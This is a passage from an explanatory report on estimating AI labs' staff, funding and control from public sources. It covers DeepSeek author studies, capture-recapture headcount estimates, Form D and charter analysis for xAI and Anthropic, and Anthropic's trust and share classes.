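Of the 49 with US experience, 19 had started in China, gone abroad and returned, while 7 had moved from China to the United States and stayed. Another 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston also looked separately at the 31 people who had worked on all five papers. They had affiliation data for 28 of them, half of whom had spent part of their careers outside China.

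DeepSeek's V3 report of December 2024 lists 197 authors: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and 2 with roles in two groups. Comparing author counts across papers can make the company's growth look faster than it was. The first paper had 86 authors and separately thanked 53 other staff, in teams such as data annotation and compliance. Of those 53, 40 became authors of later papers, so part of the increase from 86 to 197 came from a change in whom DeepSeek credited.

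Readers can spot errors in the career histories from the study's own list of US institutions. The list includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences, and Zero to Three, a charity for babies and toddlers. It seems unlikely that DeepSeek's engineers worked for all of these. OpenAlex's software probably read other text on some papers as an address and merged the records of people with the same name. According to the study, one of the nine authors with long US careers spent over a decade at Stony Brook University, but an atmospheric scientist there has the same name. The study also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although both of his degrees are from Zhejiang University, according to Exovera's profile.

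Merged records make people look more international and more experienced than they are. This weakens the study's claim that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all". They had a median of 249 citations, and the 31 who worked on every paper had a median of 501, compared with 338 for the people credited on an OpenAI model report. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters, so mix-ups have probably inflated DeepSeek's figures more than OpenAI's.

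OpenAlex can also miss time abroad, because it only records where people were when they published. Someone who took a master's degree in London without writing a paper would appear never to have left China. A "year" in the United States may be based on a single paper with a US address. The study's broad conclusion, that DeepSeek relied mostly on people trained in China, is probably still right, but its detailed figures on who stayed in the United States and for how long are much less reliable.

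An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. But the share of authors without a known affiliation rose from about 10% to 24%, so the newer percentages are based on less complete data. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, but DeepSeek's papers also credit people who have left, so this is not strong evidence that the company keeps its best researchers. Neither edition covers employees who never co-authored a paper.

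### Estimating a total from two lists

Two incomplete lists of a lab's staff can be used to estimate how many people are missing from both. Ecologists count fish this way by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. For a lab, one list could be the profiles that name it as an employer, and the other the people credited in its latest model report.

If the first list has n1 names, the second has n2, and m people are on both, the estimated total is:

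(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In an invented example, an observer finds 40 profiles and 30 authors, with 20 people on both lists. Two thirds of the authors have profiles. If the same is true of the whole staff, the 40 profiles imply 60 employees. The formula gives 41 × 31 / 21 − 1, or 59.5. Adding the ones corrects the simpler calculation's tendency to overestimate when lists are short. It also avoids dividing by zero if no one is on both lists.

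The standard error in this example is about 5, so allowing for chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 70. That range is valid only if both lists describe the same date, include only current staff, and have been matched to each other without errors. Being on one list must also make no difference to a person's chance of being on the other. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows what happens when these conditions fail.

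| Situation | Profiles | Authors | Found on both | Estimate | True staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 employees avoid both lists | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 profiles belong to leavers and 6 authors work elsewhere | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 42 |
| Different spellings hide 4 matches | 40 | 30 | 16 | 74 | 60 |

An observer whose lists contain 40 and 30 names, with 20 in common, can't tell from the lists alone whether the lab employs 42, 60 or 90 people. The estimate of 42 comes from removing the 11 wrong names and applying the formula to the remaining 35 profiles and 24 authors. Removing 11 names lowers the estimate by 18, from 60 to 42, because wrong names rarely appear on both lists and so make each list look less complete than it is.

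The estimate can be too low even if no one avoids both lists entirely, because some people are less likely than others to appear on either one. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, half of them outgoing and half discreet. Each outgoing person has an 80% chance of being on each list, and each discreet person has a 20% chance. Both lists would then have about 50 names, with 34 in common, and the formula would give an estimate of 73 employees.

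The estimate is more reliable when the lists have different gaps. Two author lists would both omit the lab's lawyers and office managers, so the result would be closer to the number of researchers than to the number of staff. Before matching the lists, the observer should remove people who have left the lab or whose papers give another employer. Names should be compared in their original script where possible. With a third source, such as patents, the observer can check whether the first two tend to miss the same people.

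### Outside estimates against Anthropic's own count

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gave outsiders an official headcount to compare with their estimates. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The job site TrueUp put the number at 4,000, crediting a data provider called Workforce.ai.

TrueUp's figure is about 25% below the official number, but it may date from the summer, since the latest arrivals on its page are from July. TrueUp also reports that the staff had grown by 171% in twelve months, or about 8.7% a month. At that rate, 4,000 people at the end of July would have become about 4,700 by the end of September, 11% short of the official number. If the count was from the end of June, the projection would be about 5,100, or 3% short.

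Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), an anonymous web page, put the staff at roughly 5,000 in June. This was probably a worse estimate than TrueUp's, even though it is closer to 5,300. At the growth rate TrueUp reported, 5,000 people at the start of June would have become almost 7,000 by the end of September. Either hiring slowed sharply over the summer or the June figure was too high.

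Commercial estimates can also be too high. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that headcounts from market research firms are often higher than those reported in the media, and that the firms don't publish their methods. It also reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the higher numbers for that company. Because estimates can be wrong in either direction, the low estimate for Anthropic doesn't justify adding a quarter to every outside estimate.

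Press reports are useful because a journalist may have got the staff count from somebody inside the lab. For its *AI Companies* database, Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff, which avoids mixing employees with contractors. But such reports appear irregularly, and Epoch AI notes that its staff counts for Anthropic and OpenAI are older than some of its other data. At a young lab, staff counts go out of date within months. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an early count by Pasricha, found that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 people in less than a year.

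One comparison can't show how accurate these methods are in general, and Anthropic was an easier case than most because it employed thousands of people, many of whom had no reason to hide where they worked. At a lab of 50 people that discourages public profiles, a handful of missing names could change the estimate by a large percentage. A published headcount needs a range, a date and a note on whether it includes contractors and interns.

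A correct headcount may also reveal less about a lab's capacity than it used to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used the company's internal data and found that by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that junior positions made up a shrinking share of its technical hiring. This is a company statement, and outsiders can't check the hours using profiles or author lists.

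### Protecting individual employees

An observer needs names to match two lists but can leave them out of the published result, reporting how many people were on each list and on both, with the date and the method. The observer can then delete the names. It is fair to name directors, officers, authors and people who have announced their jobs, in connection with those public roles.

Some employees choose to keep their employer private. An observer might still identify the employer from a conference badge or a colleague's photograph, but should not publish it. Staff with access to valuable models can attract spies, thieves and harassers, and the public learns almost nothing useful from one more engineer's name. Observers also should not obtain names by posing as recruiters or watching an office entrance.

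Records without names can still identify people. One of the first four visa applications from Thinking Machines Lab was for a "Co-Founder", a title that only a few people could hold. The case numbers also indicate the type of visa, and some types are open only to citizens of one country, so a single row can reveal a person's nationality as well as their pay. Reporting a median or range for several employees avoids this.

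Zegart and Johnston printed the names of the 31 core authors and described many people's careers in detail. Since OpenAlex seems to have merged some records, they may have attributed one person's career to another. A hospital researcher in Boston who was wrongly linked to a Chinese AI company could have trouble with an employer or a visa officer. The study's conclusions about training and migration depend on totals, so it could have left out nearly all the names.

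## Tracing funding and investors

Thinking Machines Lab offered engineers $450,000 a year before it had launched a product, so investors were paying the salaries. A funding round can leave traces in a notice to the SEC, the charter that creates the new shares, the investors' own accounts, and press releases. Each covers a different part of the deal, and a lab can lawfully skip the SEC notice.

### What Form D contains

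A company that sells shares privately under Regulation D must file Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) says that period starts when the first investor is "irrevocably contractually committed to invest", so a company can file the form before it receives the money.

| Part of the form | What the company enters | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
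| Issuer | Legal name, address, place and year of formation | The name may differ from the brand |
| Related persons | Executive officers, directors and promoters | Large shareholders don't appear unless they also hold such a role |
| Revenue | A broad range | The company may decline to answer |
| Exemption | The rule it relies on | Rule 506(b) is the usual one for venture rounds |
| Minimum investment | The least it accepts from an outside investor | Most investors may have paid far more |
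| Amounts | Total offered, sold so far, still to be sold | Correct only on the filing date |
| Investors | How many have invested | No names |
| Use of proceeds | Payments to the related persons | Nothing on other spending |

Form D has no field for the price per share, the number of shares or the company's valuation, so a report that gives a valuation "according to a Form D" must have taken it from somewhere else.

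The amounts also go out of date quickly. The SEC requires an amendment each year while an offering stays open, but not when the only change is the amount sold or the number of investors. A company that sells a tenth of its shares before filing and the rest a month later may never have to report the second sale. The total on offer can also grow by up to 10% without an amendment. The reported amount sold is therefore best read as a minimum.

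### Why many funding rounds have no Form D

A private sale that relies directly on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act needs no SEC filing. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) explains that Regulation D is a formal safe harbour under that section, so a company that follows its detailed rules can be sure of its exemption. Seattle Business Lawyer, a law firm's site, describes skipping Regulation D as an option for startups in "stealth mode", because a Form D discloses to competitors and journalists that the company is raising money, how much, and who runs it. A company that skips it gives up some legal certainty and may have to comply with state registration rules that Rule 506 would have spared it.

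*Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, a study co-written by Qianqian Yu of Lehigh University, examined almost 40,000 venture capital rounds and found no Form D for more than half of them. Filing became less common after the SEC made companies file electronically. Large rounds and those already in the news were more likely to have a form, while early-stage and high-tech companies were less likely to file. Yu's explanation, in Lehigh Business' *The Case of the Missing Form D*, is that companies weigh the risk of detection against the value of keeping information private. According to the study, "there appears to be little penalty" for not filing. Some of these companies presumably used another exemption and broke no rule, so a missing form is not evidence of misconduct.

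Anthropic seems to have raised more money without filing a Form D than any of the other labs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, published by Cape Fear Advisors in July 2026, counted 999 SEC filings since January that named Anthropic and found that the company had made none of them. If that also holds for earlier years, Anthropic raised over $100 billion without a single Form D. Finding none of a lab's own filings doesn't show that it has raised nothing. Searching the full text of other companies' filings is more useful. The 999 included other filers' Form D notices, mutual fund reports and the accounts of Anthropic's suppliers.

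### xAI's notices of 2023 and 2024

xAI did file. On 5 December 2023 its legal entity, X.AI Corp., reported an equity offering of up to $1 billion. CoinDesk (2023) took the main details from the form: xAI had sold $134.7 million, had $865.3 million left to sell, and accepted no less than $2 million from an outside investor. The form listed Elon Musk as an executive officer and director, and Jared Birchall as another executive.

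xAI's Form D showed that four investors had bought the first $134.7 million of the offering. According to a note on the form, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering*, xAI also had a "binding and enforceable agreement" for the sale of the remainder, so somebody had apparently promised the rest. *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (Wagner, 2023) described the company as still looking for most of the money. Free-text notes on a Form D are easy to miss, and this one changed the meaning of the numbers. It did not establish whether the remaining money arrived, and xAI had no duty to file an amendment when it did.

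xAI filed another notice exactly a year later. The SEC's index page for this *Form D* (2024) shows a Nevada company relying on Rule 506(b), which sets no limit on the amount but bars the company from advertising the shares. RTTNews' *Elon Musk's XAI Raises $6 Bln In New Funding Round* took two figures from the filing: $6 billion raised and 97 investors. The investors' names came from xAI itself. OODAloop lists 14 of them, including Nvidia, AMD, Fidelity and Sequoia Capital. That leaves up to 83 unnamed, or fewer if some of the 14 invested through several funds.

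The valuation came from the press. RTTNews put it at more than $40 billion, while CNBC had earlier reported a target of $50 billion. Both could be right if investors valued xAI at $44 billion before they put in their $6 billion (the "pre-money" valuation) and at $50 billion afterwards ("post-money"). Reporters often don't say which figure they mean.

### What investors disclose

A listed company's quarterly accounts can include its stake in a private lab. Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026 is unusually detailed. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it records $8.0 billion paid to Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, all for convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued the stake at $74.2 billion, with $42.2 billion still in notes and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred shares. Mistaking that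 value for the amount paid to Anthropic would overstate the payments about ninefold.

The accounts gave the stake in dollars. In November, Anthropic's amended prospectus projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Other backers can disclose much less. Listed companies need to itemise only what is material, meaning important to their own shareholders. A billion dollars would transform a small lab but may be too little for Nvidia or Alphabet to list separately, so they can include it in a total for all their private holdings. Large investment managers list their holdings each quarter on Form 13F, but the form covers only exchange-traded securities, so it omits private labs.

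A press release sometimes includes a name that a filing leaves out. The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a deal that supplies chips to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom called the beneficiary "a customer" in its SEC filing but named Anthropic in its press release. Outsiders can identify the customer by matching the dates and amounts in the two documents.

Mutual funds that own shares in private companies must publish their holdings, normally about two months after each quarter ends. Dividing a holding's value by the number of shares gives a price per share. For example, a fund that lists 40,000 shares at $2.4 million (invented numbers) values them at $60 each. This price is the fund's own estimate, so two funds may value the same share differently.

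The method fails if the fund invests through another vehicle. Destiny Tech100, a listed fund that buys into private companies, reported $134.1 million of exposure to Anthropic, or 17.92% of its assets. But it held a stake in Magnitude ANC III, a company that gave it exposure to Anthropic's Series B shares. An outsider can't calculate a price per Anthropic share from the fund's filing without also knowing the vehicle's own share count, fees and debts.

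Investors' announcements add names and sometimes amounts. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, published the release in which Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion of Series H funding at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The release listed Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital as lead investors. In the announcement on Anthropic's site, Altimeter's founder, Brad Gerstner, praised the company. Together, the two postings confirm that the round took place and that Altimeter took part. They are weaker evidence of the total, since the release doesn't break down the $65 billion by investor.

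### Using a charter to limit the size of a round

Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which rank ahead of common shares if the company is sold or closed. Each round usually gets its own series, and the charter sets the maximum number of shares in it, called the authorised shares. The charter usually also gives the original issue price, because that determines how much holders get back before common shareholders receive anything. Multiplying the authorised shares by the original issue price gives the most the company can have raised by selling that series.

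The charter of an invented lab might contain these figures:

| Series | Authorised shares | Original issue price | Most it can have raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 million | $1 | $20 million |
| B | 25 million | $8 | $200 million |
| C | 12 million | $50 | $600 million |

If a newspaper reported that this lab had raised $1 billion in its Series C round, at least $400 million of that could not have come from selling Series C shares. It might be debt or money investors had promised for later. It might also have gone to employees and early investors who sold existing shares, rather than to the lab.

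The valuation is much larger because it applies the newest price to every share. Suppose the lab also has 63 million common shares and employee stock options. With the 57 million preferred shares, that makes 120 million, and at $50 each the valuation is $6 billion. Yet the lab can't have raised more than $820 million in total from preferred shares. If a mutual fund later values a share at $60, the implied valuation rises to $7.2 billion, but the lab receives no money. For Anthropic's Series H, the $65 billion raised was 6.7% of the headline valuation.

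The cash that arrives when the round closes can be far below the maximum too. The invented lab might have used its 12 million Series C shares like this:

| Use of the shares | Shares | Value at $50 | New cash at closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for cash | 4 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Given to holders of older convertible notes | 3 million | $150 million | None |
| Sold in exchange for computing credit | 2 million | $100 million | None |
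| Due to an investor who pays if the next model passes a test | 1 million | $50 million | None yet |
| Never issued | 2 million | $100 million | None |

The lab could announce a $500 million round at a $6 billion valuation after receiving only $200 million in new cash. The noteholders probably lent less than $150 million, since notes often convert at a discount. At a 20% discount, they would have lent $120 million, perhaps a year earlier.

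This method gives an upper limit on what a series of shares can have raised, not on everything the lab has received. Loans and unconverted notes don't appear in the charter's share count. Amazon's entire $8 billion came in as notes, so the calculation would have missed it until they converted. The company can also amend the charter to authorise more shares, and a stock split changes both the share count and the price. When a lab goes public, its preferred shares usually become common shares, and the new charter may no longer list the old series. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the exhibits Anthropic filed again on 2 November included the certificate of incorporation. Readers could therefore get a copy without paying Delaware.

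Anthropic's share sale shows how quickly such a limit can go out of date. On 17 November Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, worth at most $64.4 billion before any extra shares for the underwriters. The next day the company priced 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, 26% above the earlier maximum. The company also doesn't receive all of the money from such an offering. In the 17 November version, existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of the shares and would keep the proceeds.

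### Promises, debt and computing power

Press totals for a lab's funding often combine money it has received, money it may receive and money it has to pay back. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the share-trading platform Augment, describes Amazon's April 2026 deal as $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility that becomes available as the companies reach milestones for delivering computing power, and that Anthropic would draw on by issuing convertible notes. If this facility is the same $20 billion, a large part of the reported investment was a loan that Anthropic might never take.

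Liyanage (2026), in *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic's IPO*, puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion, which equals the original $8 billion plus the $5 billion paid at once. Liyanage puts Alphabet's commitment at up to $40 billion, depending on Anthropic's performance. The two figures can't be compared as money invested, because Amazon has paid the $13 billion, while $40 billion is the most that Alphabet might pay.

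Google also agreed to buy shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. EconoTimes reports a purchase of 135,135,135 nonvoting shares at an assumed price of $74, or almost exactly $10 billion. The companies evidently agreed on the sum and worked out the number of shares from it, so even a precise share count in a filing can be provisional. At the final price of $83, the same sum would buy only about 120 million shares. If the full purchase would take Google above an ownership limit, the agreement provides for a note to cover the remainder.

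A lab can spend computing credit on a supplier's machines but not on salaries. Cash from a supplier can have a similar effect if the lab soon spends it on that supplier's services. According to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cite, OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and about half of that went to Microsoft, one of its main investors. The amount such a lab has raised is a poor guide to how freely it can spend.

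Some financing never reaches the lab. The Broadcom guarantee is part of a deal in which a separate vehicle borrows about $35 billion, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes the debt, and Anthropic pays rent for the chips. Adding the $35 billion to Anthropic's fundraising would be wrong, but ignoring it would hide a large obligation.

### Press figures against Anthropic's prospectus

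Anthropic's prospectus lets readers check what outsiders had reported. PitchBook and InterCapital had both estimated the total raised. InterCapital, an investment firm, took its number from the private-share marketplace Forge Global. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) covered Reuters' report on a leaked draft. Of the filed figures below, the total raised comes from *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026), the 2025 loss from *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (IANS, 2026), and the rest from Rijo.

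| Subject and earlier source | Earlier figure | Filed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised (PitchBook) | $126.8 billion | $141.1 billion | 10% too low |
| Total raised (InterCapital) | About $133 billion | $141.1 billion | 6% too low |
| Net loss in 2025 (Dina) | $42 billion | $41.97 billion | None after rounding |
| Yearly revenue at May's pace (Anthropic) | $47 billion | $46.2 billion, from second-quarter revenue times four | 2% too high |
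| Computing commitments (InterCapital) | Over $145 billion | About $895.4 billion | Up to 84% too low |

Both estimates of the total raised were too low by 6% to 10%, a small error for a company that had filed nothing. The filed total runs to 30 June, so it may include money that arrived after the estimates were made. The estimates may also have treated convertible notes differently from the filing. Most of the money came in huge, widely announced rounds, so a lab that announces less would probably be harder to track.

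Outsiders estimated Anthropic's spending commitments much less accurately. InterCapital's June total included no amount for the Google and Broadcom deal, because the companies had not disclosed one. Part of the gap between that total and the filed number also comes from contracts that Anthropic signed over the summer and autumn, and the filed number includes commitments from after 30 September.

The largest misunderstanding was about how much Anthropic had spent. PitchBook wrote that the company had "deployed $126.8 billion in total capital". But according to Blake, Anthropic still had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June, $28.7 billion less than it had raised. Mowshowitz puts the money on hand at $131 billion, which would make the difference only $10 billion. The higher figure may include short-term investments that mature too late to count as cash equivalents.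 "Deployed" may have been a confusing way to say that investors had put the money into the company. As a figure for Anthropic's spending, $126.8 billion is at least four times too high.

The headline loss could mislead readers in the same direction if they take it for cash spent. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that came from the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, as Franzen explains. When a lab's valuation rises, the shares it owes to noteholders become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a cost to the lab. Investors such as Amazon record gains on their side. No money moves in either case. Despite the loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

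In June, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) said that Anthropic projected positive cash flow by 2027–2028. The filing seems to show that Anthropic reached positive cash flow early, but the two figures may not be comparable because operating cash flow leaves out money spent on equipment and buildings. Anthropic also attributed part of the improvement to when customers paid and when its own bills fell due, so the improvement may not last.

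### xAI's totals and SpaceX's prospectus

The totals for xAI don't add up even before anyone compares them with a filing. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives $22.13 billion in primary funding, excluding a $5 billion debt facility. That matches the sum of the two $6 billion rounds of 2024, another $10 billion, and the $0.13 billion that xAI had sold by the date of its first Form D. If Sacra reached its total this way, it left out the $865 million that investors had agreed to put in later, unless xAI counted that money in its next round. Sacra also lists $5 billion of equity in July 2025 and a $10 billion equity round that September. If these were separate, the total should be at least $5 billion higher.

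The debt is better documented. The law firm Davis Polk advised the banks that placed $3 billion of xAI's secured notes with investors, and its *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* gives an interest rate of 12.5%, or $375 million a year. The notes are probably part of the $5 billion facility. A press total that adds this debt to the equity would include money that xAI must repay.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so the SpaceX prospectus covers the combined group. A parent company doesn't have to list every funding round of a company it has bought, and SOC Investment Group had already complained about missing information on xAI. Sacra's funding total for xAI is therefore a database estimate until someone can match it to filed accounts.

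The prospectus does let outsiders check one large source of income from xAI's data centres. In June InterCapital listed a contract under which Anthropic would pay SpaceX up to $45 billion for computing power through May 2029. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the filing gives a price of $1.25 billion a month, or $45 billion over three years. But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so at full price Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the total.

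SpaceX had not filed the contract itself as an exhibit. In a letter of 29 May, SEC staff asked whether the company had considered doing so, and the SEC published the correspondence in July. The SEC releases such letters on EDGAR after a review ends, and observers can use them to find agreements that a prospectus only summarises.

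## Finding out who controls the company

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but neither can vote on ordinary shareholder matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, takes the ownership figures from the final prospectus. The seven founders own far less but hold a majority of the votes. A list of investors therefore doesn't reliably show who controls a company. An outsider has to find out who elects the directors, who can remove them, who can change the rules, and who can sue when somebody breaks them.

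### Where to find the answers

| Question | Documents | What outsiders can read while the lab is private |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | Charter, voting agreement | The charter |
| Who can remove them? | State law, charter, bylaws | State law and the charter |
| Who can change the rules? | The amendment clauses of the charter, the bylaws and any trust agreement | The charter's clause |
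| Who can enforce the rules? | State law, trust agreement, shareholder agreements | State law |

A voting agreement is a contract in which shareholders promise to vote for each other's candidates. For example, a charter might let the common shareholders elect two directors, while the voting agreement names the two founders as those directors. A trust agreement sets out how trustees are chosen, what they may do, and who can replace them or end the trust. State registers hold neither contract, and private labs rarely publish their bylaws. A company that registers to sell shares to the public must file its charter, bylaws and most important contracts as exhibits.

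State law applies where a Delaware company's own documents don't set a rule. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. If a single share class elected the director, only that class can do so. The board must propose any change to the charter, and a majority of the voting shares must approve it. A share class also votes separately if the change would weaken its own rights. Shareholders can change the bylaws without the board.

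The clause on amendments matters as much as the clause that grants a power. If a trust can elect most of the board, but two large investors can rewrite the clause that gives it this right, the investors have the final say whenever they are willing to use it.

Public benefit corporations are hard to hold to their stated purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting it, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. Once its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's Series H round, 2% was worth about $19.3 billion. Since Anthropic's listing, the threshold has been $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Such a suit would still be difficult to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person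 could defend.

### Anthropic's description of its trust in 2023

Anthropic created Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round, and gave all of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock allowed the trustees to elect a growing number of directors, with a majority by 2027. Anthropic said it had kept the trustees from having any financial interest in the company so that they could balance the public's interests against those of its stockholders.

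Most trusts benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to further a goal, so someone else must be able to enforce its terms. According to the article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The article also mentions the supermajority that can act without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic has not published its size or the trust agreement.

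### Stein-Perlman's objection and the 2024 charter

Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and outsiders couldn't tell how many of them would have to agree. Their right to "enforce" the trust also looked like a possible loophole. Stein-Perlman, who ran a site tracking AI labs' safety practices, later reported that someone independent had said such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules.

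In June 2024 he obtained Anthropic's charter and its earlier versions from Delaware. Amending the charter to change the trust's rights required two approvals:

- from stockholders, 75% of specified votes, rising later to 85%, with an alternative route to approval;
- from the board, at least 75% of the directors.

The board's approval would become a strong protection once the trust had elected a majority of the directors. On a board of five, 75% means at least four votes, so if the trust had elected three directors, the other two would need the support of at least two of them. Before the trust had its majority, the directors elected by others might have had enough votes on their own.

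The percentages for stockholders were harder to interpret, because the charter didn't show who held the stock that counted toward them. A 75% threshold is much easier to reach if three investors own the shares than if hundreds of funds and employees do.

Outsiders could also only guess, not confirm, when the trust would get its majority. The charter defined a "Final Phase-In Date" as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. By November 2024, press reports put the total raised at $13.7 billion, but the eight months ran from the board's determination, which outsiders couldn't see.

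The charter protected the Class T stock, but whoever controls the trust controls that stock. Stockholders could get around this protection without amending the charter if the trust agreement let them replace the trustees or rewrite their duties. Stein-Perlman therefore concluded that the crucial answers were in the trust agreement, which outsiders still couldn't read.

### The months before the listing

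*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026), published in The Information on 18 August 2026, reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders stock with extra votes. The reporters relied on two unnamed people and could not learn how many votes the founders would get. Under the confirmation rule, this was a single unnamed-source report. The prospectus later confirmed the article's two main points, that the founders would get extra votes and that the trust would keep its power over the board.

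The same article put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at roughly 2%, citing another unnamed person. That figure can be checked against the filing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owned about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, with each founder holding about 1.4% and all seven together about 10%. The reported 2% was somewhat high, though the number of shares may have grown between the article and the filing.

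In early October a pseudonymous writer worked through the charter that Anthropic had amended in September. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes a board of seven seats:

- common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president;
- investors with voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi;
- the trust could fill four seats and had filled three of them, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan.

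The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. So the trust had the right to elect a majority but had chosen only half of the sitting directors, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. Narasimhan had joined on 14 April, so by 7 October the trust's choices had probably been in the majority for less than two months, which someone who had read only the charter would not have known.

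Some of this list is inferred. Anthropic didn't say who had elected Liddell when it announced his appointment, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust had.

The September amendment had replaced the trust's 1,000 Class T shares with a single one, without changing the trust's power. loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, and reasoned that any way to dismantle it had to be in the trust agreement. The charter also exempted the trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement" from its rules on transfers, which implied that the trust had signed a second unpublished contract. That contract might have restricted whom the trust could elect. A good way to find such contracts is to look up every capitalised term that a charter leaves undefined.

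Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as still undisclosed on 22 October, four days before the public filing. It also said the trust could block important decisions. In the charter, loops had found only a duty to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice would give the trust time to act through its directors, which may be what the newspaper meant.

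### The five share classes

The 26 October filing made most of the missing documents public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports 33 exhibits, including five charter and bylaw documents and a stockholders' agreement. Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 are the trust and founder agreements, which Delaware's register would never have shown.

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

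| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A limited liability company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
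| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founder share keeps 50.1% of the votes no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders also own Class A shares, so together they can cast more than that. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

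The trust's four seats and the founders' 50.1% belong to different votes, so they can't be added together. Zinner explains that the general vote fills three seats and the trust fills four, but that one of the trust's four needs an additional approval. Without that seat, the trust has only a minority. To judge how independent the trust's majority is, readers can look up in the charter who must approve that director.

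The founders control the founder share collectively through a company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) names the company's members: the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Unless most of the remaining members agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Four of the seven can therefore decide the general vote today. The share lapses once fewer than three have belonged to the company for 90 days, so with three left, two people could decide the vote.

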